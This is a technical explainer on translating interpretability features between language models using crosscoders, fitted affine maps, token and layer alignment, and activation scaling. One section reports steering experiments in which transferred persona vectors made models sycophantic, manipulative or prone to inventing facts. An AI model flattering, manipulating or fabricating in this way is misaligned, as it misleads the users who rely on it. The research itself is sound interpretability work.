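# Translating Features Between Language Models with Crosscoders and Linear Maps

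## Why a feature direction from one model cannot be used directly in another

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers and computes the next word from them. Researchers have found that many concepts, such as French text or requests the model ought to refuse, correspond to directions in the space of those numbers. They can use a direction to detect its concept or to change the model's output. But inserting the same numbers into a second model usually does nothing useful, even when the second model handles French just as well as the first. Two methods work around this problem. A crosscoder learns a single dictionary of concepts from the internal numbers of both models at once. A fitted linear map converts the first model's numbers into the second model's.

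### Directions in the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. For each token, a transformer keeps one vector, called the residual stream. Every layer adds its output to the stream, so later layers can use what earlier layers computed. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) introduced this view. The value of the stream at a given layer and token is called an activation. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, an activation has 768 numbers.

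A feature direction is a direction in activation space that corresponds to a concept or function. If a model's activations on French text lie further along some direction than its activations on English text, that direction is a candidate for the model's "French" direction. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models encode features this way. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, think it unlikely that every feature is encoded this way, but they see significant evidence for a weaker version of the hypothesis.

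A stream of 768 numbers has room for only 768 perpendicular directions, and a language model needs many more concepts than that. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) starts from the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks fit in the extra features by letting directions overlap. For example, three features can share a plane if they point 120 degrees apart. Each then disturbs the readings of the other two, but this does little harm as long as only one is active at a time.

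Superposition makes the individual numbers in an activation hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network used to undo superposition. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary, which has far more entries than the activation has numbers. For example, one entry might be active only on tokens in legal contracts.

A probe is a direction used to read a concept from an activation by taking a dot product. A sentiment probe gives a high number on a favourable film review and a low one on a hostile review. A steering vector is added to activations to change the model's behaviour. Chen and colleagues made one for the language a model replies in. They took 100 paired examples in English and another language from EuroParl, a corpus of European Parliament proceedings. They then averaged the activations over the tokens of each language, subtracted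 one average from the other and scaled the result to unit length.

### Why the coordinates differ

The most obvious obstacle is that models can differ in width. GPT-2 medium has 1,024 numbers per activation, so a feature direction from a model with 768 is too short to add to it. Padding the direction with zeros would make the addition possible but not useful, because the fifth number in one model's activations doesn't correspond to the fifth number in the other's.

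A feature direction from one model cannot be used directly in another even if the two models have equal width. In a model whose layers read the residual stream linearly, we can multiply every activation at some layer by an invertible matrix and build the inverse of that matrix into the later weights. The two changes cancel, so the model gives the same output as before on every input, although its activations are different. Murphy and Brostow (2026) use this argument in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* to show that a model's internal coordinates are arbitrary. They also show that most transformers allow fewer such changes because they rescale each activation to a standard length before a layer reads it. Under the common form of this step, later weights can absorb only rotations and reflections, with or without a uniform change of scale.

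A rotation is enough to make a feature direction useless, as an example with a two-number residual stream shows. Suppose that in model A the first number represents language (positive for French, negative for English) and the second represents formality. A French sentence has the activation (3, 1) and an English one has (−3, 1), so both are slightly formal. The French direction is (1, 0). Used as a probe, it separates the two sentences, with dot products of 3 and −3. It also works for steering, since adding six times (1, 0) to the English activation gives exactly the French activation, (3, 1).

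Model B is model A with the residual stream rotated 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x), and with the later weights adjusted to keep the outputs identical. B still represents the concept, but along (0, 1). The two sentences are now at (−1, 3) and (−1, −3), so A's probe returns −1 for both. A's steering vector moves the English activation to (5, −3), which is (−3, −5) in A's coordinates. This leaves the activation as English as before but makes it very informal.

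A smaller rotation changes the direction less. After a rotation by an angle θ in the plane, the old direction has a cosine similarity of cos θ with the correct one. If the two models' orientations are unrelated, the similarity is close to zero in a wide residual stream, because two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d in size, or 0.036 for 768 dimensions. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues, 2022) found a similarly low value in real data. It directly compared the vectors that two systems, FastText and Word2Vec, assign to each of about 20,000 English words, and the average cosine was 0.01.

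Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* found that single coordinates have some special significance in trained transformers, although in theory they should be arbitrary. It tentatively attributes this to Adam, a standard training algorithm that scales its updates separately for each coordinate. Even so, a feature direction can't be transferred directly, because coordinate 12 in one model may correspond to coordinate 400 in another. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) points out that plugging one network into another fails even if the two are identical except for the order of their neurons.

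### Two ways across

Both methods start from the same material: activations recorded in pairs while the two models process the same text.

A crosscoder takes in both activations of a pair together. Lindsey and colleagues introduced it as a variant of the SAE that reads and writes several sets of activations, which can come from different layers or different models. It computes one shared list of feature strengths and rebuilds each model's activation from that list through a separate decoder. The training loss favours accurate rebuilding from few active features. A feature for French, for example, has one strength on each token and two decoder directions, one in each model's coordinates, so the counterpart of either direction can be looked up. This works only for features the crosscoder has learned, which do not include a steering vector made by subtracting averages.

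An affine map takes an activation from the source model, where the direction was found, and estimates the target model's activation on the same token. It consists of a matrix multiplication plus a constant offset, and the matrix need not be square, so the two models can have different widths. In the example above, the correct map is the quarter-turn, and because there is no offset to estimate, the two sentences are enough to find it. A fitted map contains no list of concepts, so it will convert any vector, including a steering vector, a probe or any direction in an SAE, even if the target model has no counterpart for it.

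### Earlier maps between networks

Before the transformer existed, Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013) fitted a linear map between word vectors trained separately on English and Spanish in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*. They plotted the words for the numbers one to five and for some animals, and after rotating the plots they saw similar arrangements in both languages. They attributed this to both languages describing the same world, in which a cat is smaller than a dog. So they looked for the matrix that brought 5,000 English vectors closest to the vectors of their Spanish translations, and tested it on the next 1,000 words. With vectors trained on billions of words, the correct translation was the nearest Spanish vector 53% of the time and among the nearest five 75% of the time. On a smaller corpus, the best English-to-Spanish map took 800-dimensional English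 vectors to 200-dimensional Spanish ones.

Mikolov and colleagues only had to find the nearest word. In a deep network, the later layers must be able to use the converted activation. Stitching tests this by running the early layers of one network, converting the activation, and passing it to the late layers of another. In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) stitched image classifiers together to find out whether the differences between separately trained networks were real or only apparent. The unmodified network's top answer was wrong on 43% of images. With another network's early layers attached and no conversion, the error was over 99%. When both networks had been trained on the same images, a learned linear layer at the join reduced the error to between 43% and 50%, depending on the depth of the join. Early layers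 from a network trained on photographs of places gave higher error at deeper joins, with 65% at the fifth layer.

Bansal and colleagues used the method in 2021 to test two extreme possibilities, that every successful network has its own incompatible internals (the "snowflakes" scenario) or that all successful networks are alike inside (the "Anna Karenina" scenario). Their results favoured the second. Joining image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights added at most about three percentage points of error, whichever layer they were joined at. Joining a network trained on labels to one that had learned its features without labels added at most about five. The trained layer at the join might itself have learned part of the task, so they also tried early layers with random, untrained weights. This added a lot of error, especially when the join was deep in the network.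 All these experiments used images.

Moschella and colleagues compared models without fitting a map between them. They repeatedly retrained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, with a bottleneck of two numbers. Each run gave nearly the same layout of handwritten digits in a different orientation. If retraining preserves the angles between vectors, a description made of angles will be the same in every run. So they chose a set of reference inputs, or anchors, and described each input by the cosines between its vector and the anchors' vectors. With 300 anchors, the average cosine between a word's FastText and Word2Vec representations rose from 0.01 to 0.86. A product-review classifier trained on an English model's descriptions scored 83 out of 100 on Spanish reviews processed by a Spanish model, compared with 90 on English reviews. With raw coordinates,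 the Spanish score was 44. The method still needs paired data, in this case English reviews and their translations, because the anchors must correspond across models.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, gave the most general reason to expect feature translation between models to work. They hypothesize that neural networks trained on different data, with different objectives, are converging on a shared statistical model of the reality that produces the data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave. In this analogy, a photograph and its caption are two shadows of the same scene, and a network that learns enough about either kind of shadow ends up with a model of the scene.

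The hypothesis does not require any coordinates to match. Huh and colleagues compare models by their kernels. A model's kernel is the table of inner products between its vectors for every pair of inputs. Rotating all the vectors together does not change these inner products. In the two-number example, the inner product of the French and English activations is −8 in both models.

Huh and colleagues give three reasons why the kernels of different models should become more alike. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few. Larger models are more likely to reach the best representation. Deep networks are also biased towards simple solutions, and more so as they grow, which leaves fewer alternatives. Huh and colleagues also derive the kernel that models converge to in an idealised world of discrete events, where every observation preserves all the information about the event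 behind it. Networks that learn to tell which observations occur close together in time reach the same kernel whether they are trained on pictures or words. This kernel measures how much more often two observations occur together than chance would predict. For translation, the main consequence is that when two representations are aligned, the function that converts between them should be simple and easy to find.

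"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" offers partial evidence that models converge. On Wikipedia images and captions, better language models agreed more closely with vision models about which items are near neighbours. The agreement reached only 0.16, where 1 is perfect, and the paper leaves open whether the remaining gap is noise or real difference. It also notes that two models cannot converge on information that only one of them receives.

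In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some of the reported convergence came from how similarity was measured. Wider models score higher on many similarity measures even when their representations are unrelated, and deeper models offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for both, the researchers shuffled the pairing of images and captions many times and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. The correlation between language ability and one widely used global measure then fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation with shared near neighbours stayed at about 0.85. They conclude that models increasingly place the same inputs close together, but that there is little evidence that their overall geometry converges.

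A single linear map for the whole space needs more than shared neighbours, so the finding is evidence against easy translation between text and images. Translation between two language models is more promising because they learn from similar data. Murphy and Brostow compared language models from different families, using a version of the global measure that removes chance similarity. Activations in late layers scored 0.76 on average, on a scale where unrelated models would score about 0 and a perfect match 1.

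*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have no consensus on what different models' representations converge to, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structure is not enough to establish that models share representations.

### Information, response and mechanism

Even if probes can read the same information from two models' activations, the models may not both use it. For example, a model's activations might reveal a writer's native language even though no later layer uses that information.

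Two models can also respond similarly to the same intervention. Murphy and Brostow studied this separately from activations. For each word, they computed the direction that most raises a model's tendency to produce that word, then fitted a rotation between two models' sets of directions. They took the difference between the "elephant" and "dog" directions in Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model, rotated it into the image-processing part of Qwen3-VL-2B, and added it to a photograph of a dog. Qwen's answer changed from "dog" to "elephant". Vision models trained without labels aligned with language models in their activations but, as far as Murphy and Brostow could tell, not in these response directions, so models that share information may not respond similarly to the same intervention.

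Two models can share a feature that has the same effect on their outputs and still use different mechanisms. A mechanism is the computation by which a model produces a behaviour, including the steps that write a feature into the residual stream and the steps that read it. Suppose one model adds two-digit numbers using a memorised table of sums, and another adds them digit by digit with a carry. Both may have a direction for "the answer is 42", a map may translate one model's direction into the other's, and pushing activations along it may make both models print 42. But if a sum is missing from the table, only the model that adds digit by digit will get it right.

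## Matching tokens, layers and activation sizes between two models

Crosscoders and affine maps learn from pairs of activations, one from each model. To make these pairs, researchers must choose which token and layer to read in each model and how to scale the two vectors. Poor choices produce badly matched pairs, and a method trained on them can fail in ways that look like differences between the models.

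### Matching tokens

Tokens are easy to pair if the two models share a tokenizer, as the GPT-2 models do. Models from different developers usually split text differently. For example, model A might split "In 1989 the wall fell" into one token per word, while model B splits the year into "198" and "9". If we pair the tokens by position, "the" in A goes with "9" in B, "wall" goes with "the", and every later pair is also wrong.

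Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, solve this by comparing the text that the tokens stand for. Their algorithm starts at the first token in each model and skips whitespace and special tokens. On the example it works like this:

1. It compares the current tokens. "In" matches "In", so it records the pair and moves on in both models.
2. "1989" does not match "198". The algorithm opens a window at each token and lengthens whichever window has the shorter text, so model B's window becomes "198" plus "9".
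3. Both windows now read "1989". The algorithm keeps the activation at the last token of each window, which is "1989" in A and "9" in B, and moves past both windows.
4. If two windows never match, the algorithm keeps the pairs it already has and drops the rest of the text.

The last token is the natural choice because these models process text from left to right, so an activation can reflect only its own token and earlier ones. At "198", model B has not received the final digit, so the year could be any from 1980 to 1989. Jiralerspong and Bricken only hope that the activation at "9" captures the whole window, but in an early layer it may represent little more than a digit.

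Long windows are rare, at least in English. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson et al., 2026) extended the algorithm to four models with four tokenizers. On educational web pages, 93% of the windows contained a single token from each model.

Failures are even rarer. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the algorithm on 1,000 texts, half of them web pages and half chats. It aligned 992 between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and 991 between GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model. Of the 17 failures, 14 were chats and 14 involved special characters, such as curly quotation marks, emoji and box-drawing symbols. Ognev and colleagues limited windows to 16 tokens and aligned 99.92% of their chunks of text. Seven of their nine failures were in Khmer, Hebrew or Lao, where some tokenizers split a single character into several tokens that are unreadable on their own. The other two involved 17-digit numbers, which exceed the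 16-token limit in models that give every digit its own token.

The method loses little text, but the losses are not random. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that these losses do little harm, because a feature that occurs in a dropped text will usually occur in similar texts that do align. This is plausible for a topic such as censorship, but less so for a feature that responds to Khmer script, which could be missing from the training pairs even if both models have it.

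*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) keeps only the token boundaries that both tokenizers share and pools the activations between them. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) pairs each target token with the source token that ends at the same character or, if there is none, with the next one to end. If the source model has "1989" as one token and the target model splits it into "198" and "9", both target tokens get the same source activation. The map must then predict the target activation at "198" from a source activation that already reflects the whole year.

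Gorbett and Jana joined the body of one model to the output layer of another in 34 combinations. The share of tokens on which the two tokenizers agreed exactly correlated at 0.90 with the quality of the generated text. Poorly matched tokens may explain part of this, but the correlation alone can't separate that effect from a possible real difference between the models, whose last layers prepare different next tokens when their tokenizers differ.

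Many researchers avoid the problem by using only the final token of each prompt. This token ends at the same place in the text even when the two models use different tokenizers, and it is the only one that can include information from the whole prompt. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that the reading at this token separated true answers from false ones, and good reviews from bad, better than the highest reading over all tokens.

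This approach yields only one aligned pair per prompt, and none from the middle of a sentence. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) used 5,400 ordinary questions for its general map, whereas Jiralerspong and Bricken trained on 100 million aligned pairs.

A mismatch between the tokens used to fit a map and those it is later applied to can look like a difference between models. Chen and colleagues fitted a map between two Gemma chat models and used it to transfer steering vectors for formatting instructions, with weak results. They had computed the vectors at the final token of chat prompts, after the special tokens that mark whose turn it is, and they conjecture that the map had never learned to handle those tokens. Some instructions also had only about ten examples. Without these explanations, the weak results could be mistaken for evidence that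 the smaller and larger Gemma represent instructions differently.

### Matching layers

Layer numbers do not correspond either, since Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers and Llama-3.1-70B has 80. The simplest rule is to read activations at the same relative depth in both models. Armstrong and colleagues read them halfway through every model for refusal and three quarters of the way through for judging whether answers are correct. Sadeghi and Becker fixed a relative depth of about 0.44 in advance, then checked ten depths. In all three models, probes at the chosen layer were almost as accurate as probes at the best layer, averaged over the concepts.

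Armstrong and colleagues used a depth of 0.5 for most models but 0.75 for Qwen2.5-72B, because that model's own refusal direction works only at 0.75. At 0.5, a direction transferred from another model would probably have failed too, and they might have wrongly concluded that Qwen2.5-72B was different from the other models. Testing each model's own direction first guards against this mistake.

Chen and colleagues fixed a layer in the smaller model and compared it with every layer of the larger one using singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). SVCCA discards directions along which the activations hardly vary, then finds pairs of directions, one in each model, along which the activations rise and fall together across tokens, and averages the pairs' correlations. They chose the layer with the highest average.

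For the two Gemma-2 models, SVCCA gave nearly the same match as relative depth. It matched layer 20 of 26 with layer 33 of 42, where equal depth would give layer 32. The two methods differed more for the other pairs. SVCCA matched layer 6 of 12 in GPT-2 small with layer 10 of 24 in GPT-2 medium, where equal depth would give layer 12, and layer 3 of 6 in Pythia-70m with layer 4 of 12 in Pythia-160m, where equal depth would give layer 6. Because SVCCA averages over many directions, the best layer overall may not be the best for the one direction a researcher wants to transfer.

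No single depth seems best for every purpose. Gorbett and Jana found that linear alignment failed almost entirely at early and middle layers and appeared only in the last one or two. Ognev and colleagues, who trained a shared dictionary rather than a map, found that features read from one model explained more of the variance in another's activations at middle layers (65%) than at about 85% of the depth (60%).

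All these rules give each target layer one source layer. But one model might do in three layers what another does in one. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, therefore trained a network called MATCHA to learn which layers correspond. For each target layer *i*, it computes a weighted sum of all the source layers,

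*m*ᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ,

where *x*ⱼ is the activation at source layer *j* and the weights αᵢⱼ are positive and add up to 1. A second component, shared by all layers, converts the sum into the target model's coordinates. The weights depend on the prompt, and the second component includes a small nonlinear network, so MATCHA is not an affine map. There is no single matrix by which to multiply a steering vector.

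Sudakov and colleagues trained MATCHA on 42 ordered pairs of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using final-token activations. For comparison, they trained a version that kept the conversion step but took each target layer's input from the source layer at the same relative depth. The table shows results from two of their tests. Retrieval is the share of unseen prompts for which the correct target activation was nearest to the prediction. For the probe test, they took a probe trained on target activations to detect wrong answers to trivia questions and applied it to converted source activations. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5.

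| Source model | Retrieval, relative depth | Retrieval, MATCHA | Probe, relative depth | Probe, MATCHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of layers as target | 0.727 | 0.833 | 0.646 | 0.683 |
| More layers than target | 0.757 | 0.847 | 0.654 | 0.658 |
| Fewer layers than target | 0.686 | 0.808 | 0.664 | 0.693 |

The learned layer map improved retrieval by about 0.1 in every group. It improved the probe much less, and when the source model had more layers, the probe's gain of 0.004 was smaller than the variation between training runs. Matching layers by relative depth is a reasonable start for someone who only wants to transfer a probe.

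The learned weights mostly connect layers at similar relative depths, but each target layer draws on a band of neighbouring source layers. When Sudakov and colleagues cut the trained map down to one source layer per target layer, retrieval became substantially worse. This is a harsh test because the map had learned to use many layers. A band of layers may also predict a target layer better simply because it contains more information than one layer. The result therefore doesn't show that one model spreads over several layers work that the other does in one.

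### Matching activation sizes

Models differ greatly in the size of their activations. Sadeghi and Becker measured how much activations vary among texts of the same class, such as true answers. The average variance per coordinate was about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B, so Gemma's standard deviation was at least 600 times as large.

Differences in activation size matter most for a crosscoder, which minimises the sum of both models' squared errors. Suppose one model's activations have a length of 1 and the other's a length of 1,000. A 0.1% error in the second model then adds as much to the loss as failing to reconstruct the first model's activation at all, so training will favour the second model.

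Ognev and colleagues saw a related problem when they trained one dictionary on four models. For each token, the dictionary adds up the feature strengths computed from all four models and keeps the strongest features. Without correction, Gemma supplied 93% of the total, so its activations effectively determined which features were kept for all four models. This imbalance was not visible in the training loss. Rescaling the inputs to equal size overcorrected, reducing Gemma's share to 7%. The shares were equal only when each model's list of feature strengths was scaled before the addition.

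A plain crosscoder in the same study explained 23% of the variance in Gemma's activations and 68% to 69% in the other three models'. Gemma's low figure came from the method rather than from a lack of shared features, since the corrected dictionary, which all four models also shared, explained about 82% of Gemma's variance. The two methods differ in more than scaling, so scaling may not account for the whole improvement.

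Jiralerspong and Bricken multiply each model's activations by a constant, chosen so that their median length is √((*d*₁ + *d*₂)/2), where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the two models' widths (the number of values in each activation). Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B both have a width of 4,096, so their median length becomes 64. This puts the two models' activations on the same scale and preserves relative differences in length between tokens.

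An affine map is less sensitive to overall scale, because its matrix can absorb a constant factor, but it is still sensitive to a few huge activations within one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken found activations in Qwen up to ten times the median length, especially at the first token. With the same percentage error, an activation ten times as long adds 100 times as much to the squared error. If one token in 100 has an activation that long, it contributes more than the other 99 together, and the fit will mostly reduce the error on that token.

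Such outliers can also make two models look more alike than they are. The outliers account for much of the total variance, so a map that predicts little else can still score well on variance explained.

To prevent this, Jiralerspong and Bricken exclude activations longer than twice the median length from the training loss. The median is a good reference because a few outliers barely change it. However, the crosscoder learns nothing from the excluded tokens, so it may miss a feature that is active mainly on the first token, even if both models have it. Whether masking is necessary depends on the models and layers. Ognev and colleagues found no activations above eight times the median at the layers they used.

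Armstrong and colleagues instead divide every activation by its own length, which removes the outliers and the size mismatch between models. Dividing also loses any information in the length, since (3, 1) and (30, 10) become the same vector. Sudakov and colleagues, who predict all layers at once, standardise each layer using its own mean and standard deviation so that layers with large activations do not dominate.

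The scaling must also suit the tool that a researcher wants to transfer. Chen and colleagues fitted their maps to unscaled activations, so they could not easily transfer OpenAI's published GPT-2 SAEs, which normalise their input. They trained their own SAEs instead.

Activation size also matters when a researcher adds a carried direction to the target model's activations. Armstrong and colleagues multiply the direction by the target's median activation length and by a strength factor. For each target, they use the lowest tested strength at which the native direction makes the model refuse half of a set of harmless prompts. This was 0.1 for Gemma-2-27B and 0.8 for Llama-3.1-8B. Using 0.1 for both would have made Llama seem unresponsive to the direction, even though it responds at a higher strength.

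## Training one sparse dictionary on two models

After pairing and scaling the activations, a researcher can train a crosscoder on them. Lindsey and colleagues trained their first cross-model dictionary, which had 1 million features, on Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model from which Anthropic fine-tuned it. A fine-tuned model starts out with the same coordinates as its base model, and the two decoder directions were closely aligned for almost all shared features. Jiralerspong and Bricken were the first to train crosscoders on models with different architectures, whose coordinates do not correspond in this way. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 snapshots of each of two Pythia models to follow how features form during training.

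### From two activations to one list of strengths

Take a pair of activations, *x*ᴬ from model A and *x*ᴮ from model B. The crosscoder of Lindsey and colleagues processes them in four steps:

1. Each model has its own encoder, a matrix with one row per dictionary feature. Multiplying it by the model's activation gives one number per feature, the pre-activation.
2. The crosscoder adds the two models' pre-activations, together with a learned offset.
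3. It replaces negative totals with zero, an operation known as ReLU. The result is *f*, a single list of feature strengths for both models.
4. Each model has its own decoder, a matrix with one column per feature. Multiplying it by *f* and adding an offset gives a reconstruction of that model's activation.

In symbols, with *E* for the encoders, *D* for the decoders, and *b* and *c* for the offsets:

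*f* = ReLU(*E*ᴬ*x*ᴬ + *E*ᴮ*x*ᴮ + *b*)

*x̂*ᴬ = *D*ᴬ*f* + *c*ᴬ and *x̂*ᴮ = *D*ᴮ*f* + *c*ᴮ

The two models can have different widths because only the number of features has to match. Jiralerspong and Bricken average the pre-activations instead of adding them, and so does *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026). The choice makes little difference because training can double the encoder weights to compensate.

Training reduces the sum of the two squared errors, ‖*x*ᴬ − *x̂*ᴬ‖² + ‖*x*ᴮ − *x̂*ᴮ‖². A feature reduces both errors only if something in each model rises and falls with it on the same tokens. The crosscoder therefore pairs directions that are active on the same text. The errors don't measure what later layers do with those directions.

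### One token worked by hand

Suppose model A has a width of 2, model B has a width of 3, and the dictionary has three features: French, formal and number. All offsets are zero. On the token "Monsieur", A's activation is (4.4, 1) and B's is (0, 1.8, 1).

A's encoder row for French is (0.5, 0), so A's pre-activation is 0.5 × 4.4 = 2.2. B's row for French is (0, 1, 0), which gives 1.8. The average is 2. The table shows the same calculation for all three features, along with their decoder directions.

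| Feature | Pre-activation from A | Pre-activation from B | Average | Strength | Decoder direction in A | Decoder direction in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 | (2, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Formal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Number | −2.7 | 0 | −1.35 | 0 | (−1, −1) | (1, 0, 0) |

The crosscoder reconstructs A's activation as 2 × (2, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (4, 1) and B's as 2 × (0, 1, 0) + 1 × (0, 0, 1) = (0, 2, 1). The squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, so the joint error is 0.20. All of this error comes from sharing the strengths. A French strength of 2.2 would fit A's activation exactly and 1.8 would fit B's, but the crosscoder allows only one value for both.

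### Keeping the number of active features low

Without a limit on active features, the crosscoder could reconstruct activations well using thousands of meaningless directions at once. Lindsey and colleagues discourage this with an L1 penalty, which they add to the squared errors:

λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ (‖*d*ᵢᴬ‖ + ‖*d*ᵢᴮ‖)

Here *d*ᵢᴬ and *d*ᵢᴮ are the decoder directions of feature *i*, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. In the example, the French feature adds 2 × (2 + 1) = 6 and the formal feature adds 1 × (1 + 1) = 2, so the penalty is 8λ. Ge and colleagues explain that the formula has to include the decoder lengths because training could otherwise halve every strength and double the length of every decoder direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

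Lindsey and colleagues also considered weighting the sparsity penalty by the length of the two decoder directions joined into one long vector, √(‖*d*ᵢᴬ‖² + ‖*d*ᵢᴮ‖²). A feature with a length of 1 in each model would add 1.41 to the penalty per unit of strength instead of 2, while a feature found in only one model would still add 1. This version favors shared features, and they suggest it for work in which features specific to one model don't matter.

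The L1 penalty increases with the strength of active features as well as their number, so it shrinks what the crosscoder reconstructs. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 3 to A's activations and one of length 0.4 to B's, and λ is 1. The loss is lowest when the crosscoder reconstructs a vector of length 2.5 for A and none for B. The feature then appears to belong to A alone, although both models have it. *ChronoLens* (2026), which compares features across languages and periods, warns of this uneven shrinkage.

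BatchTopK avoids the problem by limiting the number of active features directly. In a batch of *n* tokens, it keeps the *n* × *k* largest pre-activations and sets the others to zero. Each token has *k* active features on average, but a complicated token can have more. Training no longer penalizes strong activations, which removes the pressure to shrink them. But the researcher must choose *k*, and Ognev and colleagues caution that a poor choice can mix separate features.

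### A dictionary for Llama and Qwen

Jiralerspong and Bricken used BatchTopK to train a crosscoder on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They used 100 million pairs of activations from the middle layers, half from web pages and half from chats. The dictionary had 131,072 features, or 32 for each number in an activation. Training ran for 100,000 steps of 2,048 pairs, or about two passes through the data. They started with *k* at 1,000 and lowered it to 200 over the first 5,000 steps so that features could form before the limit became strict.

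Some features in a large dictionary stop activating and never recover. Jiralerspong and Bricken counted a feature as dead if it had not activated for 10 million tokens. They added a small term to the loss that trains dead features to predict what the active ones fail to reconstruct. At the end of training, 5.6% of the features were dead.

The crosscoder explained 81.7% of the variance in the activations. This figure covers both models, so it can mask a poor fit to one of them, like the plain crosscoder's fit to Gemma. The unexplained 18% may also include directions that someone would want to transfer.

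To test whether the features were interpretable, Jiralerspong and Bricken had Claude 4.1 Opus describe each one from the texts that activated it most. Claude then had to use only the description to tell ten such texts from ten random ones. It classified 87.8% of the texts correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The test used only each feature's strongest examples, so a description could pass and still be wrong about weak activations, which are much more common.

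They also trained crosscoders on GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model, whose activations have 2,880 and 4,096 numbers.

### Translating a vector through the dictionary

A steering vector usually has no entry of its own in the dictionary, so Jiralerspong and Bricken approximate it with a combination of dictionary features. To translate a vector *v*ᴬ from model A to model B:

1. They compute the cosine similarity between *v*ᴬ and A's decoder direction for every shared feature, and keep the ten features with the highest values.
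2. They average B's decoder directions for those ten features, using the cosines as weights: *v*ᴮ = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*d*ᵢᴮ / Σᵢ *w*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ = cos(*d*ᵢᴬ, *v*ᴬ).
3. They rescale the result to the length of the original vector.

The recipe is only approximate, as the small dictionary above shows. The vector (1, 1) in model A has a cosine of 0.71 with both French and formal, so the recipe weights them equally and returns (0, 1, 1) after rescaling. But (1, 1) is half of A's French direction plus all of its formal direction, so the exact translation is (0, 0.5, 1). The error arises because a cosine ignores the length of the source decoder direction. Overlapping features cause another error, since the recipe counts what they have in common more than once.

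Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the recipe on persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits. They computed vectors for "evil", "hallucinating" and "sycophantic" behaviour in Llama without the crosscoder, then translated them and added them to Qwen's activations. For this test they used a version of the dictionary that reserved 5% of its features for each model, and they searched only the shared features.

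No single feature closely matched a persona vector. The highest cosine was 0.38 for sycophantic, 0.35 for evil and 0.26 for hallucinating, all far above the chance level of about 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions. Ten features can cover much more of a vector than one. If the ten directions were perpendicular, they would account for 54% to 73% of each vector's squared length, although overlap between them probably makes the true share lower.

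In the published examples, Qwen's behaviour changed in the expected way. With the sycophantic vector, both models flattered the user and agreed too readily. With the evil vector, Llama's replies were dark and nihilistic, while Qwen's were manipulative and predatory. With the hallucinating vector, both models invented Nobel Prize winners.

Jiralerspong and Bricken call this strong evidence that the dictionary aligns the two models, but they give only sample responses, without scores. They did not compare the translated vectors with native Qwen vectors for the same traits, so nobody can calculate recovery, the share of the native effect that a translated vector reproduces. They also did not report a control direction.

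Comparison with a random vector of equal length matters most for the hallucinating vector. The features that best matched it were mainly about style, such as formal writing, corporate or legal language, numbered lists, and colons used as separators. Only one, for satirical news with fictional scenarios, has much to do with making things up. Adding this mixture of features might make Qwen invent names just by disrupting its normal processing, which a random vector might also do. The evil vector is more convincing because its best matches included features for sadistic violence, manipulation and fraud.

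### SharedSAE

A crosscoder computes each feature's strength from both models, so reading one model's features requires running the other too. The shared strengths also cannot show whether the two encoders would produce matching strengths if each were used alone. SharedSAE, which Ognev and colleagues published in September 2026, solves both problems.

In SharedSAE, each model's encoder produces a list of feature strengths, and the sum of the scaled lists determines which 128 features are active. Each model keeps its own strengths for those features and sets the rest to zero. Half of the time during training, the selection uses only one randomly chosen model's strengths, which prepares the dictionary for use with a single model.

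The loss includes each model's error in reconstructing its own activation and a cross-reconstruction error, for which SharedSAE rescales one model's feature strengths and passes them through another model's decoder. Ognev and colleagues removed components one at a time from an earlier, smaller version. Without the cross-reconstruction error, each model could still reconstruct its own activations almost as well, but the variance explained across models fell from 0.60 to 0.04. Choosing the same features for all models was therefore not enough to make their strengths interchangeable. Without single-model selection, the variance Gemma could explain alone fell from 0.73 to 0.16.

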